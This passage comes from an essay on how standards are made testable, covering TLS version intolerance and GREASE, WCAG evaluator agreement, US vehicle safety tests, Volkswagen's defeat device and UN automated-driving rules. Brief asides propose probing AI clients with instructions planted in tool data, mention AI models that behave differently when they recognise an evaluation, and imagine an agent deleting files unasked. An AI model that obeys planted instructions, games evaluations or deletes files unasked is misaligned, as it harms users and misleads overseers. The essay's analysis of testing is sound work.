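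Anyone could have tested the rule by sending version number 3.8 and watching for the reply. But browsers had no reason to send a version number that did not exist yet, so a server that hung up on unknown numbers worked with every browser on the market, and its programmers got no sign of the mistake. Sullivan writes in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that "nothing breaks if you implement it wrong, just hypothetical future versions".

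The mistake surfaced when browsers introduced TLS 1.2 and some older servers disconnected. Rather than wait for site owners to fix their servers, most browser makers had the browser retry with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.0, until a connection succeeded. This kept the sites working, but a browser cannot tell a faulty server from an attacker on the network who is deliberately breaking the connection. In October 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0. Hardly any traffic still used SSL 3.0, but an attacker could push most connections down to it by breaking a few connection attempts.

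Hanno Böck, one of the people who scanned the internet for faulty servers, describes the sequence in his slides *TLS Version intolerance*. Servers got the rule wrong, and browsers worked around them by retrying with older versions. The retries created a security hole, so engineers needed a second workaround. In the second workaround, a browser marks its retries so that a server that supports a newer version can recognise the downgrade and close the connection. Firefox stopped retrying with older versions in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

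By then TLS 1.3 was nearly ready, with the version number 3.4, and its designers wrongly assumed that server owners had learned from POODLE. The security company Qualys scans about 150,000 of the most popular websites, and its *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* (2016) reported that 3.2 per cent of them, about 4,800 sites, rejected a hello offering TLS 1.3 in July 2016. The figure for an invented version, TLS 2.152, was 3.6 per cent.

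These shares depended heavily on what the tester sent. At the peak, Qualys had found that about 12 per cent of servers rejected TLS 1.3 and over 60 per cent rejected a version 2. TLS messages carry a second version number in their outer wrapping, the record layer, and the early tests raised both numbers. The outer number turned out to cause most of the rejections. The designers of TLS 1.3 then permanently set it to the value for TLS 1.0. Qualys changed its test to match in May 2015, and the measured failures dropped sharply, although nobody had repaired the servers.

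### How TLS 1.3 got through

Browser makers would not accept breaking 3 per cent of websites or bringing back the retries. David Benjamin proposed making the client hello look like TLS 1.2. The old version field would stay at 3.3 permanently, and the real list of supported versions would go into an extension, an optional add-on to the message. Some engineers objected that this was inelegant and that people should fix the broken servers instead. But in a probe of the million most visited sites, 1.63 per cent of those that supported TLS rejected a hello marked 3.4, while only 0.017 per cent rejected the same hello marked 3.3.

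Servers have to ignore extensions they do not recognise, just as they had to tolerate version numbers they did not recognise. The two rules were equally binding and equally easy to test. But clients had regularly sent new extensions for years, so servers that failed on them lost connections and were fixed, while new version numbers appeared perhaps once or twice a decade. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that regular exposure to new extensions kept servers compliant with that rule.

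The disguise turned out to be too thin. In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox switched on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and connections failed far more often than anyone had expected. The cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and internet providers place on a network to inspect or filter traffic. Their makers had tested them against the traffic they saw, and had assumed that parts of the server's reply which had never changed never would. TLS 1.3 had removed several of those parts as obsolete. Its designers put them back, with no function except to look familiar, and ran the experiment again. Sullivan gives the share of connections that succeeded:

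| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, before the change | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, before the change | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, after the change | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Firefox, after the change | 98.42% | 98.37% |

Chrome's failure rate had risen from 1.7 to 7.7 per cent, and after the change the difference disappeared. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. According to IETF figures, it was used more in the next five months than its predecessor was in its first five years.

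The revised text of TLS 1.3 from the IETF (2026) permits behavior that used to be a violation. A server MAY close the connection if a client puts 3.4 or higher in the old version field. Servers must now ignore unknown versions in the extension's list instead. Something still had to keep servers from breaking the new rule as they had broken the old one.

### GREASE

Adam Langley, a cryptographer who worked on TLS, compares an unused option in a protocol to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) takes up the comparison and reserves values that will never mean anything: 16 for versions, 16 for extensions, and more for other lists. A client may add some of these at random to its hello message. A correct server ignores them and picks from the real values. A faulty server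 rejects the message, so its programmers find the fault the first time they test it with such a client, instead of ten years later.

Benjamin notes that the document's rules for servers only restate or follow from rules that TLS already had. Ordinary traffic now tests those rules, as long as the clients sending these values are popular enough for every server maker to encounter one.

Choosing the values at random can hide a faulty server, because browsers automatically retry failed connections. If a server rejects one of the 16 reserved values and the browser picks a new value for each attempt, each attempt fails one time in 16. Both the first attempt and the retry then fail in one visit out of 256, and the user who sees the error probably blames the network. If the browser instead uses the rejected value for a whole release, every visit fails and someone files a bug report. Benjamin therefore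 advises clients to balance variety against consistency, and not to retry without the extra values.

Programmers could also make a server appear compliant by having it ignore the reserved values, which follow an obvious pattern, and reject all other unknown values. The document forbids this, and Benjamin spaced the values out to discourage it, but the clients that send reserved values cannot detect it. Reserved values would not expose a fault that involves only some other number. For example, an old security library had used extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 at first gave the same number to an essential extension, which is now number 51. Sullivan reports that engineers were still finding incompatible devices, including printers, in December 2017. GREASE was not designed for middleboxes either.

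### Strict or tolerant

Browsers that retried after a failure were following a respected tradition. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited the early internet standards, wrote in the specification of the Internet Protocol that a program should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that, just before this advice, Postel acknowledged that people may read the specification differently. His advice was therefore a way of coping with imperfect documents.

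Their objection is about what happens over decades. One program sends something slightly wrong, and others accept it to keep their users connected. New programs must then accept it too, or they can't connect to existing ones. In time the mistake becomes part of the real protocol, though no document mentions it. They give an example from TLS, where some widely used servers dropped the connection if the client's hello message ended with an empty extension, so every client had to end its hello with something else. The need to work with existing programs is, in their words, "a de facto conformance test suite", and it can override the written standard. They see two stable outcomes. Either most programs are strict and new ones must fix their faults before others will connect to them, or most are tolerant and new ones must tolerate the same faults.

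So they recommend that programs fail visibly on faulty input, and that engineers keep repairing both the software and the standard. They add that refusing such input works only if the specification clearly supports it and enough programs do it.

There are good arguments for Postel's advice. Thomson and Schinazi accept that a working protocol is worth far more than a perfect document, and that tolerance suits a protocol's early phase. An earlier draft, Thomson (2018), *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, conceded that the advice promotes interoperability in the short run. Tolerance also helps with equipment that never receives updates, since nobody can repair it. Strictness can also penalize a neighbour that did not cause the error. Networks exchange routes using a protocol called BGP, and they often copy parts of a message from one neighbour to the next without checking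 them. The standard required a network to reset its session with any neighbour that sent an invalid update, but many operators dropped only the affected route, and the IETF eventually wrote this milder practice into a standard. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the final version of Thomson and Schinazi's document, recorded that its approval was "broad but not unanimous".

The TLS case gives some support to both sides of the dispute over Postel's principle. Some servers closed the connection when a client offered an unknown version, and there would have been no failures if they had followed the principle and been liberal in what they accepted. But the browsers did follow it, and their tolerance let the faulty servers stay in service. Thomson and Schinazi would reply that ignoring an unknown version is not tolerance, since the standard says exactly what to do with it. That seems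 right, and it narrows the dispute to input that breaks a rule in the standard or that no rule covers.

### Why safety is harder

Refusing a connection can improve security when the weakness is visible. HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, lets a program refuse a connection whose encryption is too weak. Thomson and Schinazi credit the error code for this, and the requirements around it, with making deployed systems more secure. Both sides can see which encryption they have agreed on, and a site owner whose visitors get an error page has a strong reason to fix the encryption.

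An unsafe AI system does not face this kind of refusal. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 10,000. Every application still connects to it because its messages are in the right format, and the person who takes the advice may never learn that it was wrong. An agent that deletes files without asking will also work with every tool server, and users may well prefer it because it saves them a click. The harm may fall on someone who never used the system. A hospital or an app store could refuse uncertified products, but it would then be relying on the certifier's work, which leaves open how the certifier decides.

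GREASE's practice of putting test inputs into ordinary traffic might carry over to AI. A tool server could hide a harmless instruction in its data, such as a request to add an odd word to the next message, and disconnect any client that obeys. A client that obeys this instruction may also obey a malicious one. The test would detect only this one visible weakness, and the server's owner would have to be willing to lose customers. Browser makers had the same problem despite having far more market power. Qualys noted that users blamed the browser when a faulty site failed to load.

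## Agreement between judges of web accessibility

A web page can load in every browser and still be unusable for a blind person, so an interoperability test does not expose the fault. Someone has to examine the page and judge whether it is accessible. Many evaluators use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). W3C published version 2.0 in December 2008 and extended it with versions 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in 2023.

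WCAG 2.0 has 12 guidelines, which state goals, and 61 success criteria, which a page either satisfies or does not. W3C put 25 criteria at level A, 13 at AA and 23 at AAA. A page conforms at level AA only if it satisfies all 38 criteria at A and AA. According to its *Understanding Conformance* (2007), W3C included a criterion only if machines, people or both could determine "with a high level of confidence" whether a page satisfied it.

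### Contrast and text alternatives

A program can decide most cases of criterion 1.4.3, which covers contrast. Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against its background, as W3C's *Technique G18* explains, and large text needs 3:1. The program scales the red, green and blue values of each colour to run from 0 to 1. It then converts each value c to

c / 12.92 if c ≤ 0.04045, and otherwise ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

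With the converted values R, G and B, it computes the relative luminance of the text and of the background, and then the ratio, where L₁ is the lighter of the two:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

White has a luminance of 1 and black 0, so black on white scores 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. A grey with red, green and blue values of 118 out of 255 has a luminance of 0.181, scores 4.54 on white and passes. The next lighter grey, 119, scores 4.48 and fails. Hardly anyone could tell the two greys apart, but every correct program passes the first and fails the second.

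Criterion 1.1.1 requires an image to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose" (W3C, *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*). Screen-reading software speaks this text aloud. A program can find an image that has no text alternative, but it is much harder to decide whether "woman at a desk" is an adequate alternative for a news photograph of a minister signing her resignation. WebAIM, an organisation that trains people in web accessibility, asked how anyone would ever test whether information is "equivalent".

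### The 80 per cent target

W3C's *Requirements for WCAG 2.0 Checklists and Techniques* (2003) defined a technique, meaning a documented way of satisfying a criterion, as "reliably human testable" if "it is believed" that at least 80 per cent of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the conclusion. The definition did not require anyone to measure agreement. People later applied it to the criteria as well as the techniques. In a later draft, W3C (2006) replaced the number with an expectation of "high inter-rater reliability". WebAIM called the 80 per cent threshold "totally arbitrary".

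The target also allows more disagreement than it seems to. If 80 per cent of evaluators would pass a page on some criterion and 20 per cent would fail it, two evaluators picked at random would agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two auditors hired by a site owner would therefore give conflicting verdicts about one time in three, and the criterion would still be testable under W3C's definition.

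*Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) tested whether evaluators reach the target of 80 per cent agreement. Twenty-five experienced evaluators, who had published on accessibility or worked as consultants, separately audited four web pages that differed in layout, complexity and accessibility. They almost never reached 80 per cent agreement. Average agreement was 70 to 75 per cent, and the error rate was about 29 per cent.

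The error rate of 29 per cent is more or less the same finding as the agreement of 71 per cent. Nobody had an independent list of the true faults on the four pages, so the researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the most common verdict among the experienced evaluators. If the most common verdict was sometimes wrong, the true error rate could be higher.

The same study included 27 students with 14 hours of accessibility training. The students agreed with one another as much as the experts did, but their validity was 6 to 13 per cent lower, so they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. Experience helped most in avoiding false alarms, where the experts did 19 per cent better. A standards committee that measured only agreement would have rated the two groups as equally good judges.

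Two students picked at random gave the same verdict (pass, fail or not applicable) on 54 per cent of the criteria. If the three verdicts are equally common, two people who guess will agree a third of the time, so 54 per cent is only about 0.31 of the way from guessing to perfect agreement ((0.54 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33)).

### Why they disagreed, and whether a second judge helps

In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) had 20 students judge stored copies of some of the same pages against the 38 criteria at levels A and AA, and collected their comments. Some disputes were about scope. Judges were unsure whether the criterion on pausing moving content covered banner advertisements. For the criterion on consistent navigation, some judges looked only at the assigned page and marked the criterion as not applicable, while others opened nearby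 pages and found menus in a different order. Other disputes arose because browsers differ in how they enlarge text and highlight the selected link. Some judges overlooked a small form for entering an e-mail address.

Most of these faults are like the one in the ladder clause, which didn't specify which rung carries the load. W3C could fix them by specifying the browsers, the pages and how to treat advertisements, without rewording the criterion. Hard concepts seem to have caused less trouble than expected. The text-alternative criterion, with its vague "equivalent purpose", was among the quarter of criteria that the students judged most accurately, both alone and in pairs. The contrast criterion, with its exact threshold, was in that quarter only when they worked alone. However, three pages are too few to rank the criteria, and some high scores probably mean little. For example, the students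 also did well on captions for live video, presumably because the pages had none.

Adding a second judge still leaves many problems undetected. The best arrangement in the 2012 study pooled the reports of two experienced auditors who had worked independently, and it found at most 76 per cent of the true problems, with 24 per cent false positives.

Letting judges discuss their verdicts works less well than pooling their separate reports. The 20 students first judged a page alone and then revised their verdicts in pairs. The pairs found about 8 per cent more of the true problems, and agreement rose by about 10 per cent, but the share of correct verdicts rose only from 59 to 60 per cent. The pairs still missed 35 per cent of the true problems, whereas in the earlier study the pooled reports of two novices who had not conferred missed only 22 per cent. The two studies used different students,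 so the comparison is only suggestive, but one partner may well talk the other out of a correct finding. A participant in a 2005 discussion on the W3C mailing list worried about such influence and suggested that evaluators work in isolation.

Germany's official accessibility test has two evaluators grade a page separately on 50 checkpoints and then settle their differences together. Its supporters claim that this improves accuracy and reliability, but Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues found no evidence offered for the claim.

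Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues cite an experiment by Power and others in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

### What automated checkers cover

Software removes disagreement where it can do the testing, and it can check thousands of pages overnight, but it covers only some of the criteria. According to *How to test for WCAG 2.2*, a guide for developers, the nine criteria added in WCAG 2.2 largely need manual testing. They include whether help appears in a consistent place and whether a user can avoid dragging. A popular checker finds no violations on any page of the guide's own site, but the guide treats that result as a minimum.

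Passing a test is also weaker evidence of conformance than failing one is of a fault. W3C explains that its test rules check only specific aspects of a criterion, so people usually have to do further checks to establish that a page satisfies the whole criterion. For example, a check for missing text alternatives finds definite faults, but it can pass a page on which every image has the alternative "image".

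Language models could probably judge many text alternatives, but this would not make a criterion machine testable under the 2003 definition. The definition required a known algorithm with complete reliability, and W3C expressly excluded probabilistic algorithms. The current draft of WCAG 3 also leaves machine learning out of its definition of automated evaluation.

### The criteria in European law

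Disagreement between auditors matters more when their verdicts have legal consequences. In the EU, WCAG's criteria at levels A and AA are part of EN 301 549, a harmonised standard on the accessibility of digital products and services. The version in force dates from 2021 and uses WCAG 2.1. The National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish public body that helped with the revision, reports that the European standards bodies published a new version, based on WCAG 2.2, on 2 September 2026. It expects the European Commission to cite that version in the Official Journal on 16 December. Once it is cited, organisations that meet it will be presumed to conform with the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public-sector websites and apps, and with the European Accessibility Act, which has applied to a range of private products and services since June 2025.

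WCAG 2.1 has 50 criteria at levels A and AA, and a page has to satisfy every one that applies to it. If an auditor wrongly fails each criterion with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, a page that satisfies all 50 has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of a clean report. Auditors will often agree that a page fails but list different reasons, which makes it harder for the owner to know what to repair.

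The criteria also require pages to rely only on technologies that work with users' assistive software, such as screen readers, but W3C left others to decide which products, and how many, must support a technology. Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues warned in *Evaluating Conformance to WCAG 2.0* that if each country chose its own list of products, a website could count as accessible in one country and inaccessible in another.

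### The drafts of WCAG 3

W3C is rewriting the guidelines as WCAG 3, which it does not expect to finish for a few more years. The September draft (W3C, 2026) splits the old criteria into smaller requirements. For images, it separately requires that software can detect the image, that software can skip decorative images, that a text alternative exists and that the alternative is equivalent. Only the last of these requires judgement. W3C also plans a default set of browsers and assistive software to test against, which would close the gap that worried Alonso and colleagues, but it has not yet defined the set. Nor has it settled the contrast formula. Every program gives the same result for the current formula, but W3C may still change it because people doubt how well it predicts legibility.

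W3C (2026) accepts in a March explainer that some tests are subjective and their results may vary between testers, which is more candid than calling every criterion testable.

The drafts divide provisions into core requirements, supplemental requirements and assertions. An assertion is a dated public statement that an organisation followed some procedure, such as testing its transcripts with people who need them and fixing the problems they found. In the terms used for ladders, assertions are process requirements. W3C says that independent testers can check whether an assertion contains the required details but cannot verify the work behind it. In one proposed assertion, content authors state that they train AI models on "representative and unbiased" disability-related information.

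In March W3C was considering three levels of conformance. By September it had only one, which means meeting all the core requirements, and had moved the levels into "reporting tiers". The two lowest tiers show progress towards conformance, starting with avoiding physical harm. Conformance is the third tier, and Bronze, Silver and Gold are above it, for organisations that add supplemental requirements and assertions. W3C has not decided how many of these each tier needs, or whether assertions can ever be compulsory. Regulators could demand a tier above conformance, and would then be relying partly on organisations' statements about themselves.

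### Measuring agreement before adoption

Evaluators disagree about WCAG 2 criteria even though each is written as a yes or no statement. W3C could have found this out early, because it worked on the criteria for more than five years and an experiment like the one in 2012 needs a few dozen evaluators and some web pages. Alonso and colleagues ran a small experiment in March 2009, three months after WCAG 2 was published, with 17 students on a one-week course. At least 79 per cent of the students agreed on only 9 of the 25 level A criteria. In a longer course the following winter, 14 students reached that level of agreement on 17 of the 25, although they judged a different page. Training probably helped. Alonso and colleagues also suggested that further experiments might lead W3C to reword some criteria.

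The number of judges affects how precisely a trial measures agreement. If 80 per cent of all competent judges would agree on a criterion, the share in a sample of 25 typically differs from that figure by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points, so one such trial cannot distinguish a criterion at 72 per cent from one at 80. With 100 judges the typical error falls to 4 points, and the difference starts to become detectable. Averages over many criteria and pages, like those of Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, vary less than the score for any single criterion. The pages also have to include hard cases, or the judges will agree for the same reason they agreed about live captions.

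A committee writing an AI standard could do the same with a draft criterion such as "the answer gives no material help to an attacker". It could give 200 recorded answers to 100 security specialists, who judge them separately and explain their verdicts. If 72 per cent side with the majority on a typical answer, two specialists picked at random will disagree on about 40 per cent of the answers. The explanations might show that specialists differ on whether information already in a textbook counts as material help. The committee can settle that point in the criterion's wording, then repeat the test with new specialists and new answers.

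Some criteria will stay below the target however the committee words them. The committee can keep such a criterion and require two independent assessors, or keep it as a recommendation. Dropping it can exclude useful advice. In *Testability Costs Too Much*, published in A List Apart, Gian Sampson-Wild, a member of the working group that wrote WCAG 2.0, argued that the testability rule had kept out advice that would have made pages more accessible, including for some people with cognitive disabilities. W3C left that advice out because it believed that evaluators would disagree about it, but evaluators also disagreed about many of the criteria it included.

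## Objective tests in vehicle safety law and automated driving

W3C chose to require that evaluators be able to determine whether each of its criteria is met. Congress imposed a similar requirement on American car safety standards by law in 1966. Under the U.S. Code, every federal motor vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these standards, soon lost a court case over the objectivity requirement.

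### A crash dummy with an unspecified neck

In March 1971 NHTSA reissued Standard 208 to require cars to protect occupants in a crash even if they did nothing to protect themselves. Only 20 to 30 per cent of occupants used lap belts at the time, and 1 to 5 per cent used a lap and shoulder belt together. In practice the rule required airbags. Among other tests, a car would have to hit a fixed barrier head-on at 30 miles an hour without the dummies inside exceeding set injury limits.

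Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers sued, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on most of the substance. It held that NHTSA could require technology that was not yet ready to install, and could prefer airbags to belts even though neither was better in every kind of crash. But it also held that the standard was not objective. The court defined a test as objective if it gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, if a rational procedure can decisively demonstrate compliance, and if instruments rather than human opinion determine the result. This is roughly a testable requirement with human judges excluded, so W3C's criterion that a text alternative "serves the equivalent purpose" would not meet it.

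The problem was the specification for the test dummy, which NHTSA had taken from the engineering society SAE. The SAE committee had written it in general terms for a research tool and thought it fit only as a guide. It allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, although neck stiffness affects the forces on the head. It also left too much freedom in how to build the chest and head. Two laboratories could crash identical cars using dummies that met the specification and reach opposite verdicts.

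NHTSA replied that a better specification was coming. It also promised not to penalise a maker whose own tests showed a pass when the agency's showed a fail, if differences between the dummies explained the discrepancy. The court called this promise "illusory", because officials would have to decide whether the maker had tested properly and whether the dummies had caused the discrepancy. It declared the dummy paragraph invalid and sent the matter back to the agency, as the Sixth Circuit recalled in a later case brought by Ford.

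The court worried that a maker could not know whether NHTSA's test result would match its own. In the United States, the maker certifies that a car meets every standard, and no one else approves it before sale. NHTSA may later buy one, run the published test, and force a recall or seek a fine if the car fails. In Europe, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale.

When makers certify their own cars, a demanding test can keep cars off the market, so makers have a reason to oppose it. In 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking on new cars from September 2029. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency moved in November 2026 to extend the deadline by two years because makers might be unable to certify their cars as compliant and so unable to sell them. A clause asking for "effective emergency braking" would probably have avoided the delay but changed very little,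 because nearly all new light vehicles already have some form of emergency braking.

NHTSA published a much more detailed dummy specification in August 1973, eight months after the ruling. The airbag rule still "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", as another appeals court put it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s, though the problem with the dummy specification caused only a small part of that delay.

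Once airbags were common, a problem appeared that a better specification of the dummy's neck could not have prevented. The test dummy was an average-sized man without a seat belt, so makers designed bags that inflated fast enough to stop him at 30 miles an hour. In minor crashes, these bags killed children and small adults who sat close to them. NHTSA later attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags in low-speed crashes. The test was reliable but had poor validity for anyone not shaped like the dummy. One airbag developer had said in the *Chrysler* record that it expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard soon. In 2000 NHTSA added tests with dummies that represent small women and children, which is Kaplow's remedy of a longer rule.

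### Tests that need a driver

A test procedure has to name the parts that the tester operates, and later vehicles may not have those parts. NHTSA acknowledged in the Federal Register (2026) that many US standards are highly specific about test inputs and hardware designs that suited the 1970s or 1980s. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes how researchers reviewed 81 standards for the agency to see how they apply to vehicles with automated driving. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) lists rules on lighting, wipers, defrosters and gear shifting that assume a human driver, refer to where the driver sits, and require the tester to work manual controls. If a test begins with pressing the brake pedal, nobody can run it on a car without one, so the maker cannot certify the car.

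Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. In March, NHTSA (2026) published Zoox's petition for exemption from safety standards, including those on rear visibility, brakes, windows and crash protection. In July, NHTSA exempted the car from parts of eight standards. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, has to report problems such as crashes and stopping in bad places, and can lose the exemption. NHTSA based its decision on a finding that the car is as safe as an equivalent car that meets the waived rules. Officials therefore replaced the waived tests with a general judgement, which the 1966 law tried to avoid for ordinary cars.

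NHTSA is also rewriting the standards themselves:

| Proposal in 2026 | What would change | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes (Standard 135), June | Cars without manual controls need no pedal. The tester starts measuring when the electronic braking command goes out. | The required stopping distances |
| Lighting (Standard 108), October | Cars without manual controls need no hand-operated turn signals or beam switch. Makers may add cyan lamps to show that a car is driving itself. | Any such lamp has to meet fixed rules on colour, position and brightness |

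Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the brake proposal, in which NHTSA treats the moment of the command as equivalent to the moment when a foot presses the pedal. The definition of the starting point matters because a car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. Starting the measurement a tenth of a second later would shorten the measured stopping distance by 2.8 metres, or 4 per cent of the 70 metres that the standard allows from that speed. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that comments on the lighting proposal closed in late November. NHTSA is also changing the exemption process so that an exemption can cover cars made before the agency grants it.

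Even with these changes, the tests do not cover driving. The brake standard tests whether a car stops within a certain distance of the brake command, but not whether the software gives the command when a child runs into the road. Driving examiners and traffic police dealt with that for human drivers, but in an automated car the driving software is part of the product.

### How Volkswagen recognised the test

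Volkswagen was able to evade an American diesel emissions test because it knew the test in detail. Regulators put a car on rollers in a laboratory, drove it through a published sequence of speeds and measured its exhaust. The car's software monitored the steering wheel's position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On rollers, the steering wheel stays still while the car's wheels turn, and the speeds match the published sequence. When the readings fitted the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, which spared Volkswagen compromises over fuel consumption and wear.

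Engineers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers. They reported their results in 2014. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, on laboratory rollers. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams a mile, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable in real driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software involved.

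Any competent laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same clean result. The test met the Sixth Circuit's definition of objective while its validity for these cars was nil. Volkswagen broke a more general rule, the ban on "defeat devices", meaning anything that weakens the pollution controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The ban covered tricks that its authors hadn't thought of, though nobody could enforce it until somebody measured a car outside the test. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.)

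Cheating was only part of the problem in Europe. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the EU limit when driven on the road. Manufacturers could legally produce much of that gap by tuning engines to a gentle laboratory cycle.

The EU began work on an emissions road test in 2011 and applied it to new models from September 2017. A tester fixes an analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. Traffic, hills and weather differ each time, so the car's software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

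Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests, since nobody can exactly duplicate a drive through town. The EU handled this by setting bounds on the route, temperature and driving style, and by letting cars exceed the laboratory limit by a margin. The limit was first multiplied by 2.1, so a diesel car limited to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides a kilometre could emit 168 on the road. The multiplier later fell to 1.43, which allowed about 114 milligrams. The margin allowed for measurement error in portable equipment and gave manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the multipliers in court, arguing that they in effect weakened the limit. The cities won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the judgment in 2022 because they had no standing to sue. Even with the first margin, the road test was a large improvement on a laboratory test whose results bore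 little relation to emissions in real driving.

### Why a list of tests cannot cover driving

An exhaust test needs a representative drive, but automated vehicles must also drive safely in unusual situations, and the list of those has no obvious end. The Straits Times mentions robotaxis that drove around stopped school buses or into construction zones, froze on flooded roads and got in the way of emergency crews. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 cars in July because they might not detect heavy smoke. A committee could add a test for each of these afterwards, but the tests would still not cover the next unforeseen situation.

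Simply driving a lot is not a practical substitute either. American roads see a little more than one death per 100 million miles. Suppose an automated system is exactly as dangerous as one death per 100 million miles. The chance that it drives N miles without killing anyone is

e^(−N / 100,000,000),

which falls below 5 per cent only when N reaches about 300 million. If Zoox deployed 2,500 cars and each covered 150 miles a day, they would need 800 days without a death to rule out that rate with the usual confidence. The software would have changed many times by then, and the public would have been the test subjects.

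### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, after about ten years of work. The rules set a general aim that a system be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a central principle. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance metric and is built around the safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to the official record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated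 Driving Systems* (2026).

The maker has to supply evidence of four kinds, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | What the authority examines | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | An audit of how the maker finds, tracks and fixes hazards, from design to retirement | A well-run organisation can still build a car with a flaw that it did not think of |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The maker selects the evidence |
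| Simulation, track and road tests | Results, and whether the simulator and test sites are credible stand-ins for real roads | The tests cover only the situations that somebody chose |
| Monitoring and reporting in service | Data on how the cars behave after release, including a recorder in each car | People may be hurt before the data show a problem |

Suppose a maker's safety case claims that its car responds safely to stopped school buses. The argument is that the car recognises the bus and its folding stop sign, and halts until the sign folds away. The evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters, 200 runs on a track and 50,000 miles near schools. If all 200 track runs used the same model of bus in good light, they do not show that the car would stop for an old bus at dusk, and an assessor can demand more tests before accepting the argument. After release, the maker counts how often its cars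 pass a stopped bus, and even one such pass is evidence against the claim.

The benchmark of a competent and careful driver can be made precise when the task is narrow. Guidance in the earlier UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways, describes a model driver who needs 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h that driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes act, and a system that hits something the model driver would have avoided falls short of the benchmark. The drafters didn't try to set such numbers for driving in general. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text, makers explain how they interpret the benchmark. They may compare their system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and the text doesn't presume that any of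 these is better. Two makers could therefore hold their cars to different levels of care and both claim to meet the rule.

The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms because countries belong to different treaties. The United States, Canada and China voted for a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty, which leaves each country to write the content into its own law. Most European countries and Japan belong to a 1958 treaty, under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The version for that treaty has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object by the end of January 2027.

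Mutual recognition makes the general wording riskier, because one authority's reading of "unreasonable risk" then applies in dozens of countries. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rule on the competence of approval authorities also covered those that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that it covered only the authority that grants it. So a country may have to admit a car based on a safety case that its own experts have never assessed. The forum is writing guidance so that manufacturers, authorities and inspectors apply the rules in the same way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative said that its national version would add more detailed provisions, which may give China more checkable rules than any other country.

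### UL 4600 and the case for judging arguments

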